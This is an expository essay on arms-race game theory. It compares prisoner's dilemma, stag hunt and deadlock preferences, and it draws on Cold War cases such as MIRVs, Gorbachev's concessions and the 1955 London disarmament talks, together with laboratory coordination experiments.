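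Steve Weber compared these two cases with a third, anti-satellite weapons, to explain why rivals could agree on some strategic weapons. Building on Axelrod's work, he argues that the superpowers used many strategies broadly like tit-for-tat, but that only those close to what he calls "enhanced contingent restraint" promoted cooperation. If Weber is right, answering restraint with restraint and arming with arming is not enough to explain cooperation, because governments also did this in the cases where cooperation failed.

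The payoffs for missile defences and MIRVs also differed. A National Academies history of the negotiations reports that planners had no doubt that a heavy MIRV attack would overwhelm any defence then feasible. A state that broke the ABM Treaty would therefore have spent a great deal on a system its rival could defeat, so the temptation to cheat was small. American engineers had developed MIRVs partly to defeat Soviet defences. MIRVs, which the superpowers failed to limit, thus made it easier to limit missile defences.

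The United States could expect an advantage from MIRVs for some time, because it began deploying them in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union. If a round lasts a year and the standard payoffs apply, restraint would have required a δ of at least 0.87 (0.5 to the power 1/5). A breach of a MIRV ban would also have been harder to detect. Satellites could photograph a silo but could not count the warheads inside the missile, so a ban raised difficult questions about inspection. Both differences made restraint less likely, even if the underlying game was the same.

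*Diverting the Arms Race*, a history of the US–Soviet arms control talks, describes a struggle between the Nixon White House and the US arms control agency over a proposal to "stop where we are". It treats the decision to go ahead with MIRVs as a self-defeating mistake by Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger. On that reading, mutual restraint was better for the United States than mutual deployment, and the White House gave too little weight to what would happen once Soviet engineers caught up. But the White House may have expected to stay ahead even after both sides had MIRVs. In that case it would have preferred mutual deployment to mutual restraint, as in deadlock, and no promise of Soviet restraint would have changed its decision.

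According to the National Academies, military proponents of an American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system argued that the Soviet Union could not afford the race that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had predicted. Even if the Soviets tried, they argued, the United States could stay ahead by taking the initiative. The proponents lost the argument, but not necessarily because everyone else had come to prefer restraint for its own sake. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) maintains that supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. An official who backed the treaty because it favoured the United States did not need the threat of Soviet retaliation to keep supporting it.

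The superpowers never signed a treaty banning anti-satellite weapons. President Biden's administration later made a pledge like Kennedy's, promising not to carry out tests in which a missile fired from the ground destroys a satellite and scatters debris. The result was different this time, as Bunn reports that scores of countries joined the initiative but Russia and China had not by June 2023.

### Why matching moves do not identify the game

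Case studies like these may give too much weight to dramatic moments. Other researchers have looked for reciprocity in long statistical series. They score each reported act of one government towards another on a scale from cooperative to hostile and total the scores for each week, month or year. They then estimate how far a government's behaviour depends on its own past behaviour, which indicates bureaucratic routine, and how far it depends on other governments' recent behaviour towards it, which indicates reciprocity. A common technique is vector autoregression, a set of regressions that use the past behaviour of all the governments to predict the present behaviour of each.

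Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, criticise earlier studies for measurement errors and for ignoring China. Soviet conduct towards the United States, for example, might have been a response to China, which a study of only two countries could miss. They found that all three powers combined routine and reciprocity in a fairly stable mix, with complex and unequal links among the three relationships. This supports the premise, common to tit-for-tat and GRIT, that a cooperative act can influence the other side. But the scores used in this kind of study combine diplomacy, trade and military acts, so they describe a relationship as a whole and cannot establish how either superpower ranked the outcomes of a ban on MIRVs.

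Reciprocity is also consistent with games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, matching the rival is the best choice even in a single round. In repeated chicken, as Oye explains, the threat of reciprocity can deter a player from trying to build a reputation for never swerving. States may even match each other without any strategy. In the equations that Lewis Richardson devised in 1919, as Fearon describes them, neither side makes a choice, and each builds at a rate that depends on the other's arms and its own population's resistance to the expense.

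Fearon doubts that any standard repeated game suits an arms race, because weapons accumulate and a state can use them to attack. He disagrees with Oye, who thought that military budgets left future options fairly stable. Oye's approximation is reasonable when each side has thousands of warheads and adds a few dozen, but poor when both have very few, since a handful more might make an attack succeed.

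In the simplest version of Fearon's model, a state can conquer its rival if it has at least m times as many arms. If the states value conquest enough and are patient enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. With m = 1.5, they stop at three units each. At two units each, one more would give a state a ratio of 3 to 2, enough to win, but at three each it would give only 4 to 3. With m = 3, they stop at one unit each. An observer who saw both sides stop at the same time might infer a tacit bargain, but each would have stopped because another unit would gain it nothing.

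A government that could gain an advantage without fear of retaliation would take it in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, so such a case would be the best evidence for telling the two apart. The closest case may be 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and took bombers off alert without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, replied with similarly large cuts, and Bunn calls the result the fastest nuclear reductions ever. A repeated prisoner's dilemma explains this response poorly, because a collapsing state had little reason to count on decades of future cooperation. Moscow may by then have wanted no advantage, as Gorbachev's earlier concessions also suggest. But a government that could no longer afford or safely guard its weapons would have had reason to cut them whatever Washington did.

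## Stag hunt: states that arm only from fear

In a stag hunt, even a government that wants no advantage may arm, because holding back is risky unless its rival is sure to do the same.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability q. If A holds back, it expects qR + (1 − q)S. If A arms, it expects qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is at least as good if

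q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

R − T is what A loses by arming against a rival that holds back, and P − S is what A loses by holding back against a rival that arms. Solving for q gives the trust threshold:

q* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back will therefore still arm, even though it wants no advantage. The threshold rises as S, the payoff for being caught unarmed, falls.

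| Payoff for being caught unarmed (S) | Trust threshold (q*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.80 |
| −7 | 0.90 |

Jervis argues that a hunter who would die if he missed a single meal is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He also cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. They disagreed about S, the payoff for holding back while the other side arms, so they could have reached opposite conclusions from the same estimate of Soviet intentions.

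A government has a reason for doubt that the hunters lack, even if it trusts its rival today. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a missile takes years to build, so A has to estimate what B's government will want when the missile is ready as well as what it wants now.

Mutual restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt, because both sides get more from it than from mutual arming. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a second criterion, risk dominance. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) explains that an action is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a player who is equally likely to choose either action. Restraint is risk dominant if q* is below one half. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, restraint against such a player is worth 2 on average and arming is worth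 2.5, so arming is risk dominant.

### Laboratory stag hunts

Experiments can show which criterion people follow, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In one of the best-known, published in 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck assigned 64 people to each of three stag hunts with the same trust threshold, 0.8. The participants played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with randomly drawn partners. The table gives the share who chose the cooperative action, as reported in Dal Bó and colleagues' reanalysis. The rates for the third game also include a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

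| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, T, P, S | 45, 35, 40, 0 | 45, 40, 20, 0 | 45, 42, 12, 0 |
| Cooperated in round 1 | 53% | 70% | 75% |
| Cooperated in round 8 | 31% | 55% | 71% |

Since fewer than 80 per cent cooperated at the start, defection was the better reply in all three games. The margin was widest in the first game, where cooperation fell fastest. Battalio and his co-authors had designed the games to vary this margin, which they called the optimisation premium. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* disputes the premium's importance, because defection was also nearly free of risk in the first game, where it paid 35 or 40, whereas in the third it paid 12 or 42. The follow-up experiment found that varying the premium had no effect when the relative riskiness of the two actions was held constant, while changing the relative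 riskiness had a large effect.

The first game also differs from an arms race in that defecting alone is worse than mutual defection. The second game has the right ranking of outcomes. By its eighth round, cooperation ranged from 13 per cent in one group to 88 per cent in another, although all the groups faced the same payoffs.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment. In its main version, 70 students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts at once for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each time. Players always earned 90 points each for mutual cooperation and 60 for mutual defection. In eight of the games, a player who defected alone earned more than under mutual defection, as in an arms race.

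| T | S | Trust threshold | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 30 | 0.86 | 51% | 21% |
| 85 | 20 | 0.89 | 39% | 11% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation was risk dominant only in the first of these eight games, and it increased with experience only in that game. For a given T, cooperation in the last round fell steadily as the threshold rose. But the game with T = 85 and S = 40 has a higher threshold than the one with T = 65 and S = 10, yet five times as many students were still cooperating in it at the end. The students seem to have cared more about how badly they would do if their partner defected than about how much they would lose by defecting needlessly. If governments behave similarly,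 protecting them against a rival's breach may encourage restraint more than the formula implies.

Students who played only the game with T = 65 and S = 20 also cooperated far more often than those who played it alongside fifteen other games. In the earlier experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed, some groups reached full cooperation even though defection was risk dominant. A government's trust threshold therefore indicates how fragile restraint is, but not whether it will fail.

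### Fear of the other side's fear

The participants in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, but a government has to guess whether its rival has the preferences of the stag hunt or of the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how such doubts can reinforce each other. In its best-known example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he expects the householder to. Schelling asked whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two rational players who understood their predicament.

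Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that it could. In their model, each government knows how strongly it is inclined to arm but not how strongly its rival is. A few possible governments would arm whatever the rival did. The rest would prefer that neither side arm, but they differ in how much risk of facing an armed rival they will accept.

Suppose that 2 per cent of possible governments always arm, and that each extra percentage point in the chance of facing an armed rival makes another 1.5 per cent arm. A 2 per cent risk then makes another 3 per cent arm, which brings the total to 5 per cent. But every government can work this out, so each now faces a 5 per cent risk, which brings the total to 9.5 per cent. The next totals are 16, 26, 42, 64 and 99 per cent, and then everyone. Two governments would therefore be certain to arm even if both wanted mutual restraint.

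If each extra point of risk made only another 0.5 per cent of governments arm, the total would rise from 2 per cent to 3, then 3.5, and settle at 4. Both examples have the same number of aggressive governments, but they differ in how many peaceful governments are nervous enough to arm when the risk rises slightly.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) uses a simpler model, with only two kinds of state and no such chain reaction, to show that restraint requires trust on both sides. Suppose B is certain that A is peaceful, but A thinks B is probably exploitative. A arms out of fear. B knows what A believes, so it expects this and arms too, even though it trusts A.

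Peaceful states can also turn against each other because they misread each other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a repeated game in which a state sometimes mistakes restraint for aggression. If both states learn of each mistake, two peaceful states eventually trust each other. If only the mistaken state sees the false evidence, its rival cannot tell whether the hostile response came from an error or from hostile intentions, and the conflict can become permanent. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had concluded from a one-round model that conflicts between two peaceful states are probably a small share of all conflicts. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, such conflicts can be common even if mistakes are very rare.

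Governments could try to end the doubt by declaring their intentions, but even an aggressor has a reason to claim to be peaceful, because every government wants its rival to disarm, whatever its own plans. Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can still help. In their model, peaceful governments and aggressors both send friendly messages. The nervous governments in between send hostile ones, because they care most about knowing what the rival will do, and a hostile message makes that certain. A government that receives a friendly message can therefore rule out the nervous governments, which would have spread the fear. If aggressors are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. If they are common, a government needs stronger evidence of its rival's intentions than messages.

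### Kydd's model of reassurance

Kydd's answer was a costly signal, an act that a peaceful state is willing to take but an exploitative one is not. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model and tests it. In the model, a state is either fearful, with stag hunt preferences (R = 2, T = 1, P = 0, S = −1), or exploitative, with prisoner's dilemma preferences (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1). Each state knows its own type and believes that its rival is fearful with probability t, which Kydd calls trust. With these payoffs, a fearful state in a single round arms if t is below the trust threshold of one half.

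In Kydd's model, the states play twice. The first round is a trial with all payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake. Each state then sees what the other did and chooses again for the full payoffs. The first round works as a signal if fearful states hold back and exploitative ones arm, because each state then knows which type it faces.

An exploitative state could hold back in the first round in order to deceive its rival. This costs it α against either type, since it gets α instead of 2α from a fearful rival and −α instead of 0 from an exploitative one. In return it gains 2 in the second round if the rival is fearful, which is worth 2t on average. Deception does not pay if

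α ≥ 2t.

A fearful state that holds back gains α in the first round and 2 in the second if its rival is also fearful, and loses α if the rival is exploitative. It will take the risk if t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α. If t is below one half, this means

α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

A concession has to be large enough that an exploitative state would not make it just to win its rival's trust, but small enough that a fearful state would survive if it had misjudged its rival.

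| Trust (t) | Smallest stakes that deter deception | Largest stakes a fearful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The upper limit always exceeds the lower one, so Kydd claimed that two fearful states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. When trust is at 10 per cent, a concession worth a fifth of what is ultimately at stake is just large enough, and one worth more than a quarter is too dangerous. A government that knew its rival's payoffs only roughly could easily choose a concession outside the range. The game also always has an equilibrium in which both types arm in both rounds. Kydd set it aside as unrealistic, but a government that expected its rival to ignore every concession would have no reason to offer one.

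Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, had argued that suitable concessions rarely exist. Yoder and Haynes tested this claim in an experiment with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. They assigned types at random, told both players the chance of facing a fearful partner (one third, one half or two thirds), and varied α from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, each player guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

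The results were in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were fearful, so cooperating was weak evidence of a player's type. At the highest stakes the figure was nearly 85 per cent, but fearful players cooperated less often. Pairs of fearful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes had been intermediate.

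But the effect was much weaker than in the model, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. When the initial chance of a fearful partner was one third, between 60 and 80 per cent of fearful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Players also remained uncertain after seeing the most convincing signals. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how people behave.

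### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd used the end of the Cold War as his historical test. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he argues that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, persuaded American leaders of his intentions by taking steps that an expansionist would have avoided. Three of Gorbachev's arms concessions show how much the size of the step mattered.

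The first was a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, which began on 6 August 1985. Gorbachev extended it several times and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. An exploitative government could easily have done the same. It would have lost some months of weapons development, could have restarted at any time and might have turned Western opinion against American testing. The eighteen months of unanswered restraint were a real sacrifice, but in Kydd's terms α was too small to separate the two types clearly.

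The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was a larger step. It banned both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under unusually intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had also dropped the demand that the treaty compensate for British and French nuclear weapons. Since the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads, a fearful government could make this concession safely. But an exploitative government might have accepted the treaty too, because it removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes and left the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops in Europe untouched.

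Gorbachev addressed that advantage at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, when he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to remove assault-landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly to advance. A government that hoped to invade or intimidate Western Europe would have given up the forces best suited to the purpose, while one that feared attack would have lost much less, since it still had a very large army and a nuclear deterrent. Of the three concessions, this one best fits Kydd's description of a costly signal.

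The rival explanation is that economic decline left Gorbachev little choice. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2001), attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to a failing economy and the growing cost of isolation from international production. If an exploitative government with the same budget would have made the same cuts, then the cuts were not evidence of Soviet preferences, however large they were.

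The concessions only partly fit this explanation. The test moratorium saved little money, and the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy missiles it had already paid for. A government that cared only about money could also have tried to trade the tanks for Western cuts. But better relations promised Western credit and technology, and a slower American build-up for Moscow to match. The timing is also ambiguous. Soviet growth had already slowed in the 1970s, when Leonid Brezhnev's government deployed new missiles in Europe and invaded Afghanistan, so decline did not automatically produce restraint. By 1988, however, the slowdown had lasted much longer and a collapse in oil prices had cut Soviet export earnings.

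The two explanations can also both be true. Economic trouble may have convinced Soviet leaders that an advantage over the West was no longer worth what it cost, which would have moved T below R and turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For Western governments, the practical question was whether Soviet restraint would survive an economic recovery. Troop cuts could not show that it would, because a richer government could raise new divisions. The loss of Eastern Europe in 1989, when Gorbachev let its communist governments fall, was far harder to reverse. A later Soviet government would have had to reconquer its former allies to regain forward bases for an attack on the West.

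## Deadlock: states that prefer the race to the agreement

Reassurance can end a competition driven by fear, because a government that arms only from fear has no reason to continue once reassured. A government with deadlock preferences would keep arming, because it ranks the outcomes T, P, R, S and so would rather see both sides armed than neither.

### Why repetition, trust and inspection fail

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side holds back because cheating would bring back mutual arming. That threat does not deter a government in deadlock, which prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. Under the formula for repeated play, restraint requires the discount factor δ to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). In deadlock P is greater than R, so this threshold is always above 1, and δ cannot exceed 1. With T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, for example, the threshold is 4/2, or 2.

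Trust doesn't help either. A government that was certain of its rival's restraint would compare T with R, and arm.

Inspection makes a treaty safer to sign, which matters only to a government that wants what the treaty offers. Suppose a government would keep an agreement itself and thinks that its rival will comply with probability c. Signing is then worth cR + (1 − c)S and refusing is worth P, so it should sign if

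c ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, c must be at least one third for a government to sign, and good inspection might raise it that far. With the deadlock payoffs above, c would have to be 3, which is impossible for a probability. To an outside observer, however, a government that thinks c is too low looks the same as one that prefers P to R, because both refuse to sign.

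One government with deadlock preferences is enough to block an agreement. If only A has them, B could spend years offering concessions and better inspection without persuading A, unless B also offered something that changed A's payoffs.

Oye, drawing on Wagner, advises scholars who observe a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the states failed to realise a shared interest, much as medical students learn to consider common illnesses before rare ones. The advice usefully puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a shared interest existed. But only a count of cases could establish that deadlocks are more common than failed prisoner's dilemmas.

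### What a government may gain from a race

The simplest reason for a state to prefer an arms race is that it expects to win. It then expects mutual arming to give it superiority, as the Nixon White House may have expected from putting multiple warheads on missiles. A government may also reject a limit that would fix its place below a rival because it wants a higher rank, as Germany perhaps did when it built its battle fleet before 1914.

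A rich state may also hope to exhaust a poorer one. A programme that costs each side $50 billion a year takes 2 per cent of a $2.5 trillion economy but 10 per cent of a $500 billion one. If the richer government counts its rival's hardship as a gain, it may prefer mutual arming to a cheap and stable freeze.

Some governments want a weapon for reasons that have little to do with whether their rival has it too. In the 1950s, American officials valued atomic bombs as a counterweight to the Soviet Union's mass armies. A ban on atomic weapons alone would have removed that counterweight and left the armies in place. A state may also need a weapon against a third country that has not joined the talks.

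Finally, the preference for arming may come from groups inside the state. Armed services, weapons laboratories and manufacturers can gain from a programme that leaves the country no safer. If they can block a treaty, the government will act as if it preferred the race, even if its leader does not.

Domestic politics can also mislead foreign observers. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, notes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to persuade critics at home that the country was strong enough to accept a treaty, and could not argue that it was too weak to do without one. Some Western analysts believed these claims and concluded that Soviet leaders felt strong, even though the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States.

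### Racing to test a rival's strength

Hawks sometimes defend a build-up as a way of finding out which side can bear the strain. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) turned this view into a formal model, and Arlt's *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018) works through it step by step. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A demands a larger share, and B accepts or refuses. Each then spends part of its national income on arms, which improves its chances in a war but leaves less to consume. A makes a second demand, B replies, and each decides whether to attack.

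If B knows A's income, neither side needs a race. Both can work out what A could extract after a build-up, so they settle on a suitable division at the start and buy only enough arms to deter each other.

Now suppose that only A knows whether it is rich or poor. A demands more territory either way. If B thinks A is probably rich, B gives way, and a poor A's bluff succeeds. If B doubts this, it refuses. A rich A then builds enough to make war a credible threat, and B concedes in the second round. A poor A builds only enough to deter B, and the territory stays as it was.

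In an invented example, B loses 10 by conceding. If it refuses and A is rich, it loses 14, because it spends 4 on additional arms and then concedes anyway. If it refuses and A is poor, it loses nothing. If r is the probability that A is rich, B does better to refuse when 14r is less than 10, that is, when r is below about 71 per cent.

No race in this model ends in war, because A's spending reveals its income before either side decides whether to attack. Kydd concludes that a race may even make war less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. He also finds that arms control is hardest to achieve when states most need it, which is when uncertainty about at least one side's ability to afford a race could turn a dispute into war.

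The reassuring conclusion depends on what the states are unsure about. In Kydd's 1997 model, also described by Arlt, states doubt each other's motives and the side that strikes first has an advantage. Two states that are both content with the existing division may then arm out of fear, take each other's build-up as a sign of aggression, and go to war. The later model leaves out that danger. It also allows only one round of arming, so it cannot represent a long race in which the balance keeps shifting.

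In the later model, a rich A prefers racing to a freeze that leaves the territory where it is. This deadlock does not extend to every agreement, because A would accept a concession from B instead of racing. A negotiator who offered only a freeze might think A's refusal was final, even though A and B could settle if B knew how strong A was.

### The disarmament talks of 1955

In the spring of 1955, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were discussing disarmament in a United Nations subcommittee in London. On 10 May, the Soviet delegation accepted much of what the Western governments had been asking for. It agreed to the British and French proposal to limit the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million troops each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. A ban on nuclear weapons would take effect only after states had made three quarters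 of the conventional cuts, and they would destroy their nuclear stocks while making the remaining quarter. The Soviet plan also included international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, and an end to nuclear tests. The delegation conceded that a state might still be able to make nuclear weapons in secret.

Western delegates at first welcomed the offer, but the subcommittee adjourned on 18 May. At a summit in Geneva in July, President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. When the subcommittee met again, the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all the positions the United States had taken there before Geneva. The talks went on until 1957 without producing a treaty.

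On the public record, this looks like a failed prisoner's dilemma. Both sides said they wanted disarmament, each suspected that the other would cheat, and nobody could enforce an agreement. The Soviet Union was also making the kind of conciliatory moves that Osgood later recommended in GRIT. It signed a treaty on 15 May to end the occupation of Austria, and in August it announced a cut of 640,000 troops. A supporter of GRIT could conclude that American leaders, above all Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, were too suspicious to recognise an opportunity.

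Evangelista used declassified American documents to challenge that explanation. He accepts that the two sides had nearly agreed on the main terms by May, but finds that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so he classifies the game as deadlock. In his view, tit-for-tat explains the case badly because it treats each state as a single actor and ignores domestic pressure to arm, while GRIT puts too much weight on the misperceptions of individual leaders. His sources include a memorandum from Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, to Eisenhower, dated 28 June 1955. The Reagan administration refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989.

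Four months before the Soviet offer, officials had already argued about whether to seek disarmament at all. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records a 4 January meeting between Dulles, Wilson, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and their advisers. The Defense Department had submitted a paper that sounds like deadlock. Its basic position, as a State Department official summarised it, was that no disarmament would serve American security "for the foreseeable future".

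Defense officials gave more ambiguous reasons. Wilson's deputy, Robert Anderson, said the United States would probably keep an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union. General Herbert Loper added that no inspectors could fully account for the nuclear material each side had already produced, so a ban could not guarantee that the weapons were gone. These are arguments that c was too low, and a government could make them sincerely while preferring mutual disarmament to a race. The Soviet Union later conceded part of Loper's point in its proposal.

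Loper also named political steps, such as agreeing to a treaty for Austria, that would reveal a change in Soviet intentions more easily than a disarmament treaty would. The Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty five days after making its offer in London, yet Washington moved away from its earlier disarmament positions. This favours Evangelista's explanation only modestly, because Loper had also mentioned German unification and free trade, and Moscow had not given way on either.

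Dulles doubted that the United States could work out a plan with a powerful country it did not trust. He still wanted to keep trying, partly because the world would take a refusal as a sign that the United States wanted to keep its nuclear superiority. A government would negotiate for the sake of appearances even in deadlock. But when an official asked whether to design a plan that Moscow would find as unacceptable as possible, Wilson rejected the idea and said the plan should be fair to both sides. Loper and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission also agreed to make an honest effort.

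Eisenhower may have ranked the outcomes differently from the Defense Department. According to Dulles, the president had said that if the world could get rid of nuclear weapons, he would not insist on conventional cuts, because American industrial power would deter a general war and help win one. Wilson wondered whether Eisenhower still thought so now that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear weapon.

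The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Evangelista's. The American government did not want the agreement on offer in May 1955, and powerful officials opposed any agreement they could foresee. It is less clear that the government as a whole would have preferred an arms race over disarmament it could verify.

### How to refute a claim of deadlock

A government that rejects a low ceiling may still prefer a higher one to no limit at all, so a deadlock over one limit may not extend to another. Later in the talks, the American delegation proposed a first ceiling of 2.5 million troops, well above the level in the Soviet offer. It explained in a paper for the Soviet delegation, published by the State Department, that deeper cuts would require more inspection than Moscow would accept at the start.

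Troop cuts may not even have required a treaty. In December 1959, Khrushchev (1959) proposed to the Communist Party's leadership that the Soviet Union cut its forces by 1 to 1.5 million, even if other countries did nothing. He argued that missiles and nuclear weapons now protected the country and that a smaller army would help the economy. Those preferences put the Soviet side closer to harmony, while Evangelista finds an American deadlock over a comprehensive treaty in the same rivalry.

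States' rankings of the outcomes also change, so a deadlock in 1955 did not prove that there was one in 1963. The superpowers signed the test ban eight years after the London talks stalled, when they had new leaders, a narrower subject to negotiate and growing public anger about fallout.

When states sign an agreement, they are not in deadlock over its terms, whatever their motives. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes the common view that a shared understanding of strategic stability was the basis for cooperation on START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. But even if Washington and Moscow were still competing, each preferred that treaty to what it expected without one.

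Failed talks are harder to interpret because anyone can say afterwards that one side never wanted a deal. If the failure is the only evidence, that claim can explain any failed talks and cannot be tested. It needs other evidence, such as private papers in which leaders compare a reliable agreement with continued arming, or a government's response when its rival meets the conditions it set. A government that prefers the race should raise new objections when its old ones are resolved, while one that fears cheating should become more willing to sign as inspection improves.

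If 1955 was a deadlock, Eisenhower would have rejected the Soviet terms even if inspectors could find every hidden bomb. A record of him saying whether he would accept them on that condition would therefore be strong evidence either way. He discussed disarmament with the National Security Council on 30 June 1955, but when Evangelista wrote, the government was still withholding part of what he said.

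## Telling a fearful rival from an expansionist one

A government has to respond to a rival's new missiles long before archives open that might show why the rival built them. Threats may make a fearful rival arm faster, while concessions may encourage an expansionist one to ask for more. Robert Jervis contrasted these possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He used "spiral model" for the account based on fear and "deterrence theory" for the one based on ambition, which later writers renamed the deterrence model.

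### The spiral and deterrence models

In the spiral model, two states have differences they could settle, but each thinks the other threatens its vital interests. One state punishes or threatens the other, expecting better behaviour. The second state, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it.

In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand. Its opponent makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the expansionist concludes that threats work and makes new demands. When the opponent finally stands firm, the expansionist does not believe the warning, goes too far and sets off a war. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, this sequence requires two misjudgements, one by each side, whereas a spiral requires only the mistaken belief that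 punishment will work.

The same teaching handout lists three explanations for that belief. Leaders think well of their own conduct and assume that the rival does too, so they take its hostility for malice. Schoolbooks leave out the harm a nation has done to its neighbours, so its citizens do not see why anyone would fear it. Governments tend to expect a threatened state to give in, when it is more likely to resist.

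In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, but doubts that either war fits well. He thinks Hitler would have fought even if he had understood his opponents, and that British suspicions of Germany before 1914 may have been correct. In his view, supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about what a particular state wants.

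The fearful state of the spiral model usually has stag hunt preferences, since it would restrain its arming if it felt safe. The expansionist of the deterrence model usually prefers arming alone to mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. But motives and games do not match exactly. A government might want to be the only one with missile defences because it fears an attack, and so have prisoner's dilemma preferences without any wish to expand. An expansionist might prefer a freeze to an expensive race. The games also treat preferences as fixed, while the models describe how a rival's beliefs and aims change with how it is treated.

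Growing hostility does not prove that the spiral model applies, because the two sides' goals may have conflicted from the start. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis argues that their dealings mostly revealed incompatible goals. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept it.

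Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war and that Britain and France blundered into it over an insignificant quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they were competing for control of North America from the start, and that their early moves were small only because each side expected a quick, easy victory.

### What each mistake costs

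With two possible motives and two policies, there are four combinations.

| | Rival arms from fear | Rival arms for gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | Its fear grows and a spiral may follow | It holds back if it believes the threat |
| **Conciliation** | Its fear eases and both sides can arm less | It demands more and doubts later warnings |

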